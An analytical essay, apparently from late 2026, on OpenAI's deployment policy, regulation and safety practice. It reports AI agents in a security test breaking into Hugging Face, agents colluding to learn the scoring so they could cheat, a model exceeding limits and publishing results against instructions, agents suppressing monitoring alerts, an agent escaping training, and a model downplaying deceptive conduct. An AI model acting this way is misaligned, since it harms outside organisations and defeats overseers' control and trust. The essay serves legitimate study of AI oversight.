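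Institutions were quick to discuss AI but slow to make binding rules, roughly as one would expect of legislatures. That delay becomes a problem when the technology speeds up. A legislature that started in December 2026 and took as long as California did would finish in October 2029. Even at the pace of SB 1047, which was vetoed 22 months after ChatGPT came out, it would finish in October 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, before either date.

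### Whether OpenAI slowed the rules down

A company that releases AI early so that society can write rules should not obstruct those rules. Critics say OpenAI has obstructed them, and they have a good case for 2024 and 2025. Altman had told senators in May 2023 that later models should need a licence. In August 2024, OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047 that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also said that rules of this kind should come from the federal government, a position that carried little risk for OpenAI because Congress was unlikely to pass any.

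In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports a single national policy in place of state AI laws. The fund campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law similar to SB 53. The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's, but because of his position, few legislators probably gave much thought to the difference.

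OpenAI had respectable reasons for some of this. Even a careful developer would find fifty different safety laws a nuisance, and a single national standard would protect people in every state. Many others opposed SB 1047, including companies that had never asked for regulation, and the decision to veto it was Newsom's. The veto may have delayed regulation in California by about a year. The greater loss may have been SB 1047's requirements for the period before training began, a stage that Altman later conceded the companies' own rules had neglected.

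By 2026 the company's position had changed. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. It also wanted a federal law requiring CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, to evaluate the most capable models. *Sam Altman says the world must accept AI's 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to monitoring models during development. In September it endorsed four more California bills waiting for Newsom's signature. One would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. This is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, because it denies a would-be attacker the materials whatever model they have.

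Lehane wrote that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. This is how adaptation is supposed to work, and OpenAI deserves credit for saying so openly. Its support for SB 53 committed it to little, since the law was already in force. Its support for extending the law was a larger commitment, because the extension would bind OpenAI's own laboratory. OpenAI would also be bound by a rule it now favours, which would require developers to promptly tell any organisation whose security their models have got past. OpenAI's own agents had just got past an organisation's security.

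Preemption, the power of a federal law to cancel state ones, remains in dispute. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on frontier safety once a "comprehensive" federal framework exists. Lehane calls the route to that framework "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards and Congress then adopts them. Nothing would be lost if Congress copied the states' rules and added mandatory testing, but if it passed a weak law and called it comprehensive, the country would lose its only binding safety rules. OpenAI's 2026 positions will be worth most if it opposes a weak bill even though such a bill would suit it commercially.

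### What made institutions act

In most of these cases, institutions adapted after public use began, but that alone doesn't show that public use caused the change. The best evidence that it did is from 2023, when Senator Hawley said the hearing with Altman couldn't have happened a year earlier. The EU's AI Act is weaker evidence because it was already under way, and ChatGPT at most changed what the final text said about general-purpose models. DARPA and the drafters of DNA screening rules instead worked from predictions of what AI would be able to do.

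People also learned less from using AI than OpenAI had hoped. In November 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the company wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the gap between how people used it and what it could do was immense. Someone who uses a model only for recipes learns little about its other abilities.

American policy was busiest in the ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53, its $1 billion pledge, its call for mandatory federal rules and the White House accord all date from those weeks. In late September the United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. The agents were not serving customers when they broke in, and nobody learned of the break-in by using ChatGPT.

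Public use probably still mattered indirectly. By 2026 a billion people had some idea what an AI system was, and many of them relied on one. A break-in by an unknown program from an unknown laboratory might have been covered only as technology news, though nobody can test what would have happened without ChatGPT. But if familiarity makes people willing to listen and incidents make them act, a developer can provide much of what institutions need by promptly disclosing its failures, including those of models it has never released.

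## Failures inside the laboratory in 2026

The two most instructive failures that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 came mainly from models that no customer had used. The theory of gradual release hardly accounts for such failures, because it assumes that the danger grows as stronger systems reach the public. EXPOSURE, the assumption that the public encounters systems close to the strongest in existence, is false for any model that stays in the laboratory. The damage at Hugging Face was to an outsider, although RECOVERY, the assumption that people can undo a failure or repair the damage, should be safest in the laboratory, where a company can switch off a model that nobody else relies on.

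### The long-running model

OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work alone for very long periods and had given some of its staff limited, monitored access to it. The model was good enough to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its permitted limits.

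OpenAI's existing tests had missed this. Many of its controls also checked one action at a time, and a long series of acceptable actions can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that reviews the whole task and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

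OpenAI concluded that the episode "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. That is a fair reading, since a small group found the problem and the company could stop the model without inconveniencing a billion people. The evidence that the repair worked is weaker, because OpenAI tested its own safeguards and gave no figure for how much more they caught.

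Even here, recovery was incomplete. The model once published its results on a public website, despite instructions to report them only inside the company. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but outsiders had already read them and later used the method in their own work. The results were a harmless improvement on a public benchmark. If they had been dangerous, OpenAI could not have recalled them, just as it could not have recalled a downloaded copy of GPT-2.

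### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was also testing how well several models could find and exploit security holes, with safeguards reduced to measure the models' maximum capability. Agents in the tests went outside their limits and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the exercise. Most of these agents ran on a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026).

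OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had been in contact, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those agents seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

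The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents acting outside their limits during training |
| 27 June | A security alert went off; the staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the affected internal system offline |
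| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly |

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it told the public within about a day. But about seven weeks passed between the first sign and a proper investigation. When it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it knew within three days that something was wrong. The faults were very different, and flattery is easier to see, but the comparison supports OpenAI's point that a large public notices problems. Inside the laboratory there were few observers, and those who saw the early signs did not get the message to the people who could have acted.

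OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some safeguards. A model that refuses to attack anything can't show how well it attacks. That reason doesn't extend to monitoring, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person needn't affect the agent's score. OpenAI already monitored much of its other internal work this way, but not these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. (A company finds it easier to catch a failure it has already studied, so the next one may be harder.)

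OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it traced the break-in to its own agents. It had restored access to that model several weeks earlier, so the new safeguards were probably in use elsewhere in the company while the agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged deliberately leaving those safeguards off in the security tests. TRANSFER, the assumption that lessons carry over, usually concerns the next model, but in this case a lesson failed to carry over from one part of the company to another.

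Public use would not have prevented these failures. Customers could not have reported the prototype's faults, and what they saw of GPT-5.6 Sol would have misled them. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack the surrounding computer systems in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. A model that misbehaved in one laboratory run out of 100 might then misbehave for customers in only one out of 10,000. People who use a well-protected model don't learn how it behaves without the protection, which is how the company's own researchers may be running it.

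Recovery went better than it might have, mostly because of Hugging Face. KQED reported that the company found the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. OpenAI then disabled and locked away the prototype. No OpenAI customer data was affected, but the agents had copied private code and some other internal data from Hugging Face, and nobody can make those secret again. Hugging Face is a technology company with a security team and its own AI agents, whereas a school district might not have noticed the intrusion. OpenAI's models had also reached Australian government websites and tried to break into one belonging to the US Department of Education, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*.

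Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had also seen similar behaviour in their own testing. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during its security tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involving GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's release policy probably didn't cause the problem, since Anthropic has been slower to release some models and had the same problem.

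### The pause, and where the computing went

On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that its models used to run code during training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The pause covered only some research and no products. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

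OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", because it had also found signs that its unreleased Astra model might be a critical cybersecurity risk. By 6 September it was describing the pause as a step it had taken after the break-in. Both events probably mattered, but it is hard to judge whether the company learns from its failures without knowing how much it would have changed if it had not had the Astra findings.

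OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the inference computing (the computing used to run models) that it monitors. A company with a fixed supply of chips would therefore need 120 units to do what used to take 100, and could do about a sixth less of this work. This reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does, whereas a two-week pause takes up 4% of one year. Monitoring may be the larger sacrifice, but it is more useful because it operates while the models are running.

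The most revealing figures concern the week after 7 August, when OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure systems. The computing it allocated to Astra-class models in reinforcement learning, which had already dropped, fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total beforehand:

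| Per 100 units of computing | Before the restriction | The week after |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The restriction cut use of the riskier models by more than half and total computing by about 2%. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

The restriction worked as containment, since a possibly dangerous model ran much less and in a safer place, but it gained little time. As with a ban on large training runs alone, researchers can keep finding better methods and apply them to the strongest model when the restriction ends. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* adds that the figures measure what a restriction achieves inside one company that wanted it to work. With several companies, a rival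 could also take over the work.

One week is a short time, and chips moved to weaker models may produce less progress than they would have on Astra. The chips may also have gone to safety research, which OpenAI said it was moving to the secure systems first, but its figures don't separate safety research from other uses. A pause meant to give safeguards time to catch up would have to limit total computing or specify how the freed chips will be used. For example, a company could promise to give alignment research half the computing it takes from a restricted model, and publish the result.

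### Disclosure, dissent and outside evaluators

When failures happen in the laboratory, everyone else depends on the company to report them. Nobody outside OpenAI would have known about the long-running model's behaviour if the company hadn't described it, and Hugging Face had no way of identifying its attacker. OpenAI reported a great deal. Its technical account of the break-in ran to 37 pages, and the outside investigators published 91 more the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In October Altman said that more disclosures were coming, though none as serious. When a failure involves a security flaw, OpenAI gives the affected organisation time to fix it and often leaves disclosure to them. This is normal and sensible practice in computer security, but it means some failures may never become public, because victims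 have their own reasons to keep quiet.

The outside inquiry had a narrow scope. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the warnings in May or the later attack on OpenAI's systems. Their scope also excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and planned repairs. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation*, one reader said no other industry would call such a report independent, and asked for the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. Another pointed out that the investigators couldn't run the prototype themselves and had to use OpenAI's own models to read the transcripts. A third quoted a footnote in which the investigators described one of those models playing down an agent's plainly deceptive conduct.

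These objections limit what the inquiry can establish about OpenAI, but they weaken its findings about the agents less. The investigators took no payment, saw more than a thousand unedited transcripts, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. In late July, before the inquiry reported, METR proposed that companies log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

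California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and that this is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He counts the Hugging Face break-in as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) and calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

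The alert of 27 June helps the state's case on foreseeability, because staff had traced it to agents in a security test, and the tests resumed on 7 July after a second, worse alarm. Other laboratories have the same problem, which is a reason for general rules but doesn't show that OpenAI took enough care. OpenAI has a better complaint, which Boone's account brings out, that a company that published less would have given Bonta less to cite. His evidence includes OpenAI's own disclosure in October that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its own research on how hard capable models are to supervise. The obvious remedy is to make reporting compulsory, so that companies are no longer at a disadvantage for being candid.

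People inside the company also have to be able to object. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Their letter says he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement (Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

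Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. Confidentiality is a legitimate concern, and a company that can't trust its staff with secrets will give evaluators less access. But silence also does harm, as OpenAI's own experience that summer shows. Somebody noticed the agents in May, but the concern didn't reach the people who ran the response in July. If employees don't know when raising an alarm counts as a breach of trust, some will say nothing, even if every dismissal was justified.

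Outside evaluators could see some of what employees are afraid to report. Until recently they often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier, and that some of the worst risks come from internal use. In September Altman promised to give evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

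Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that, for Apollo's part of the work, six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with defined limits on what they can see. They will study whether models try to undermine the methods meant to control them or their successors, including during training and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly describe the restrictions it worked under, which would at least let readers tell whether the inquiry was narrow.

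In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the pledge, but he thinks the four choices are good and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Six people with limited access are a great improvement on none. But OpenAI narrowed its promise within two months and could narrow the next agreement too, so the arrangement will be worth more once OpenAI can no longer end it alone.

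### Whether internal use counts as iterative deployment

In November Altman described the break-ins as learning experiences and mentioned iterative deployment in the same remarks, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's employees are real users, and their experience with the long-running model improved its safeguards. If iterative deployment only means that a developer learns from use, internal use qualifies.

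Another stated purpose of the policy is to give society time to adapt, but internal use does not do this. The public first read about the long-running model's failures after OpenAI had restored access, and about the rogue agents after they had broken into another company. In both cases, people had no chance to object before OpenAI took the risk.

A defender of OpenAI can answer that every careful release must begin with a stage when only a few people use the model. Critics who want longer delays are asking for more of that stage. This reply is strong, and it exposes a weakness in the case for late release too, because delay protects the public only if the laboratory can contain the model in the meantime. OpenAI's laboratory failed to do that in July. While a strong model stays inside the laboratory, it may still endanger outsiders, and fewer people are in a position to notice.

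Public release doesn't obtain everyone's agreement either, but people generally consent to shared dangers through law. People who live under a flight path, for example, rely on a regulator rather than approving each aircraft. OpenAI accepts something close to this. It wrote in September that AGI must be "democratically governed", after an informed public debate, and it has asked California to require monitoring during training and testing. A developer could also notify a regulator before it starts using a new class of model internally. The notice would describe what the model can do, how the company will contain it, and who might be hurt if containment fails. This would have involved a regulator on the public's behalf, though still without asking Hugging Face.

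## When to hold a system back, and how much harm to accept

A regulator who received such a notice would need rules for when to hold a system back. OpenAI has been writing such rules for itself since 2018, and so far, for nearly all of them, it has also judged whether it was following them.

### From the Charter to the safety case

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger might be a rival with a better-than-even chance of success within two years. When it took on investors in 2019, OpenAI added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if those investors got nothing.

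The condition for that promise may now have been met. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think an AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and Anthropic, which has some claim to be safety-conscious, is at least level with OpenAI. The two companies are still competing. OpenAI could answer that it reached AGI first, since Greg Brockman greeted its Astra model with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). In the same interview, Altman said that people define AGI very differently and that arguing over whether we have reached it can obscure how much is happening. He has a point, but a promise that depends on somebody being close to AGI means little without a definition of AGI.

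The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise as surviving with the rest of the Charter. Altman did not repeat it in his April 2026 principles. He wrote that OpenAI expected periods when it would have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This covers more dangers than the Charter clause did, but does not specify what would trigger such a period. The 2023 promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* to change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifted has the same weakness, because OpenAI did not explain how it would measure either.

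The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, is much more definite. The revised version covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI rates a model High if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
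| Biology and chemistry | Helps someone with basic training make a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes a threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown holes in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or delivers a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
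| What OpenAI must have | Adequate safeguards before release | Adequate safeguards during development as well |

An internal safety group reviews the test results and advises OpenAI's leaders, who decide. The Critical level for self-improvement corresponds to research moving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. METR put Anthropic's pace in October 2026 at about twice the historical rate. A company could therefore speed up a great deal, leaving everyone else much less time to prepare, without reaching the level at which the framework's strictest requirements apply.

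Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, under the 2025 revision, OpenAI would also no longer treat mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI planned to handle persuasion through its usage rules and by looking for misuse after release. Two years earlier, Altman had told senators that the ability to manipulate people's beliefs was one of two thresholds at which a model should need a licence.

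Another clause allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that if attackers can already get a capability elsewhere, withholding it from everyone else achieves little. But if every developer adopts such a clause, the most careless one sets the minimum for them all. In 2018 OpenAI had promised to end a race with a careful rival by helping it. The 2025 clause doesn't contradict that promise, since it concerns careless rivals, but the company's rules had shifted toward how to behave while a race continues.

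The framework has affected real systems. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution and released it with extra safeguards. By The Next Web's dates, Astra went on sale 27 days after OpenAI confined it to more secure systems because of early evidence of a Critical cybersecurity risk. The threshold changed where and how OpenAI worked on the model, but did not keep it from customers for long.

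OpenAI's newest rule covers training. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI prepares a safety case before major reinforcement learning runs, in addition to its reviews before release, and that he hoped other companies would build on the idea. Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it and that it is aligned with their intentions.

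This reverses the burden of proof. Under the framework, work goes ahead unless tests reveal a danger, but a run that needs a safety case can't start until somebody has argued convincingly that it is safe. Preparedness ratings are based on tests of an existing model, whereas a safety case for a training run has to be made before the model exists. Its writers have to predict how capable the run will make the model and whether they would notice if it misbehaved, so they rely heavily on TRANSFER. The evidence is also getting weaker. Mowshowitz, discussing Pachocki's essay on the state of AI, quotes Michael Chen's view that "all three pillars of a safety case look about to fall", because models may soon be highly capable, hard to monitor and of doubtful alignment.

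| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | Has it bound OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist a careful rival (2018) | OpenAI, with the rival | The rival's odds of reaching AGI, and its values | No known case |
| Change course if harms outweigh benefits (2023) | OpenAI | Unspecified | No known case |
| Preparedness Framework (2023, revised 2025) | OpenAI's leaders | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Yes, most clearly with Astra |
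| Safety case before training (2026) | OpenAI | A written argument about control, monitoring and alignment | Unclear from outside |

A cancelled run would be the best proof that the last rule constrains OpenAI. The company has stopped work before, but mostly because something had already gone wrong. Besides the summer pause, it halted training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI said this came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Stopping after an accident is better than carrying on, but a rule is supposed to stop the work before an accident happens.

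### Why the companies began to talk of slowing down

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki, signed an open letter arguing that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The request was modest, because having the option to slow down does not commit anyone to using it.

In September the companies' leaders went further. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, published on the 6th, argued that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but did not think that would be enough. He wanted governments to turn voluntary commitments such as the Preparedness Framework into mandatory safety standards, enforced by auditors, agencies or international bodies.

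Pachocki wrote in his essay that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because that was the only way to remain at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating such research was probably not what the field should collectively do. Both statements can be true, because each company does better by speeding up whatever the others do, even though all of them would be safer if none did. That is a strong argument for binding rules rather than relying on any company's restraint. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for self-improving AI at OpenAI, made a similar point in response to the essay. He said voluntary slowdowns are great, but without shared safety bars the only question is which company causes the next incident.

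In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published a few days later, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear after AI agents attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside each company, then setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

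Amodei also said he had not wanted a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. He compared studying alignment in the weak models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn so much from the models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

This is close to the argument Scott Alexander constructed on OpenAI's behalf in 2023, that a developer should save its time for when the models are worth studying. Amodei's version vindicates part of OpenAI's theory, since researchers did need strong systems to work on. But next year's models will be more informative, and the same reasoning could justify putting off a slowdown until then. A developer can use it to decide when to slow down only if somebody also sets a danger level and requires the pause to begin before models reach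 it.

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day, and Reece quotes him as saying that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Kanchwala reports that in a longer statement soon afterwards, Altman insisted that "pacing" did not mean "stopping". He wanted a "narrow middle path" between humanity losing control of AI and one person, company or country gaining enough power through AI to impose its outlook on everyone else.

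The second danger is an objection to some ways of slowing down. If governments let three approved laboratories continue and stopped everyone else, those three would control the most powerful technology in the world. But it's a weak objection to slowing everyone equally, because speed concentrates power too. A company whose AI improves itself fastest may leave the others behind.

By 30 November, OpenAI and Anthropic were proposing different ways to restrain AI development. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, thought Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman were more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

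Amodei slows development with a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also reported delaying the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He considered the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

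At present, a two-week wait would slow development only slightly. If each model takes 90 days to help build the next, the wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days and cuts the number of generations in a year from about four to three and a half. If models could build their successors in 7 days, the same wait would cut the number from 52 to 17, and a 60-day wait, which Amodei also discusses, would cut it to about 5. A fixed delay therefore slows a company little until self-improvement becomes very fast, which is when the delay matters most. Anthropic could still use its previous model for research during the wait.

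OpenAI proposes a series of limits on AI capability. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would therefore have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, nobody could tell whether OpenAI had broken its word.

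Neither man wants to halt AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a halt is infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the premise that careful management can make the risks very small. He grants that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

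### Scams, hacks and pathogens

AI will do some harm however slowly it advances, and in October 2026 Altman described how much he would accept. When a Politico interviewer asked how his view of regulation differed from Anthropic's, he said the world should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his principle that we should accept risks that are bounded and understood but refuse catastrophic ones. Altman said he would not restrict access enough to guarantee no scams or major hacks, because he expected people to do vastly more good than harm.

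Some principle of this sort is unavoidable. We allow cars, kitchen knives and email even though criminals use all three. We still have to decide which dangers to accept and which justify holding a system back.

Scams fit the principle well because each one takes no more than its victim has. The losses are also numerous and mostly separate, so the worst year won't be enormously worse than an average one. Suppose AI is worth $100 a year to each of a billion people and helps swindlers take $10,000 from each of a million others. The gains total $100 billion and the losses $10 billion. A tenth of the gains would repay every victim. But Altman's principle only compares totals, so it is satisfied even if nobody repays them, and the people who lose their savings may not be the people who gain.

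Altman also counted major hacks among the acceptable harms, but the principle is hard to apply to them because many organisations use the same software, so a single flaw can hurt all of them at once. If 999 hacks in 1,000 cost $10 million each and the other one cost $500 billion, the average would be about $510 million, 51 times the cost of a typical hack. A company that had studied 100 of these hacks would have a 90% chance of having seen only small ones, and it would then conclude in good faith that the risk was bounded and well understood. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but Amodei fears that a later one might do much more. Damage on the scale he describes would count as severe harm under OpenAI's own framework. A major hack can therefore fall on either side of Altman's line, and a company can't tell which from its experience with ordinary hacks.

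An engineered pathogen that spreads from person to person has no natural limit, and under Altman's principle we should plainly refuse that risk. But we can't reduce it to zero, since almost any model that helps biologists might also help one who intends harm. Suppose a model adds one chance in 10,000 each year of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and its medical uses save 5,000 lives a year. The added risk amounts to an average of 1,000 deaths a year, a fifth of the number of lives saved. Someone who only compares totals will release the model, but someone who takes the ban on catastrophic risk seriously will not, because the world can't recover from such a pandemic and try again. Altman's principle doesn't specify how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and any company that sells such a model has in effect chosen a threshold.

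Altman expects somebody to make a pathogen with a model eventually, so the choice is hard to avoid. In his principles, he proposed building defences that work against any pathogen. If hospitals could detect and treat a new disease within days, a pathogen would be a more limited danger. How much risk is acceptable therefore depends on vaccines, laboratories and health services that OpenAI doesn't control, and on how widely the defences are adopted.

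### Who decides that a risk is bounded

At the moment, the companies decide whether a release's risks are bounded. In mid-September, Altman said he was "very confident" in the industry's ability to develop AI safely, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman 'Confident' Industry Can Police AI Safety* (2026). His chief scientist had just warned against continuing at full speed for much longer. These statements are compatible if Altman's confidence includes a willingness to slow down. But a company collects most of the revenue from a release and bears few of its harms, so it has a strong incentive to conclude that a doubtful risk is bounded.

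In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow, but he still wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration that could require tests and block or reverse a release. A regulator might be slow and might know less than the company, but it would not be judging its own product, and it could hear from hospitals, banks or software hosts before a release could harm them.

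According to 凤凰网, Altman said at the New York Times's DealBook summit on 18 November that OpenAI had to balance safety against progress and could not please everyone. He said that if the company simply moved as fast as it could, people would beg it not to kill them all. He also defended iterative deployment there as facing reality.

Gradual release works for scams, because OpenAI can watch how swindlers use its models and improve its defences each month. It also works for most hacks, but not for the rare disastrous one, and with a contagious pathogen the first incident may kill millions of people. Before OpenAI can responsibly learn from a release, it has to know that the worst outcome is tolerable. That knowledge has to come from contained tests, from specialists in disease or computer security, and from the sort of theorising about future systems that Altman distrusts.

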